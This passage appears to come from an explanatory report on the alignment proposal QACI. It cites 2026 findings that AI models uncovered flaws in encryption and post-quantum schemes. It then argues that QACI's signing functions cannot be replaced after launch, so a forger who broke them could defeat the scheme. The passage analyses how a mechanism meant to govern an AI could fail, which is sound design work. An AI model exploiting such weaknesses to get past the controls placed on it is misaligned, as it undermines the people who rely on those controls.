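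Other results from 2026 support this. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) reports on a benchmark in which models found a previously unknown design flaw in one encryption scheme and an error in the published security proof of another. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in part of the cryptography the internet relies on (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are mathematical and had always been there. The companies did not name the algorithms, but they recommend moving to post-quantum standards based on different mathematics, which suggests that the flaws affect public-key schemes rather than hash functions.

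Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that attacks the mathematics behind two of these standards faster than earlier methods, but only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. The cryptographers who assessed it recommend combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. QACI's designers could do the same by requiring several unrelated functions in each signature, so that a forger would need a shortcut for every one.

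QACI's designers would have to choose the hash and signing functions before launch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, but QACI's formula is fixed once the AI starts, so nobody could replace a signing function that turned out to be easy to break.
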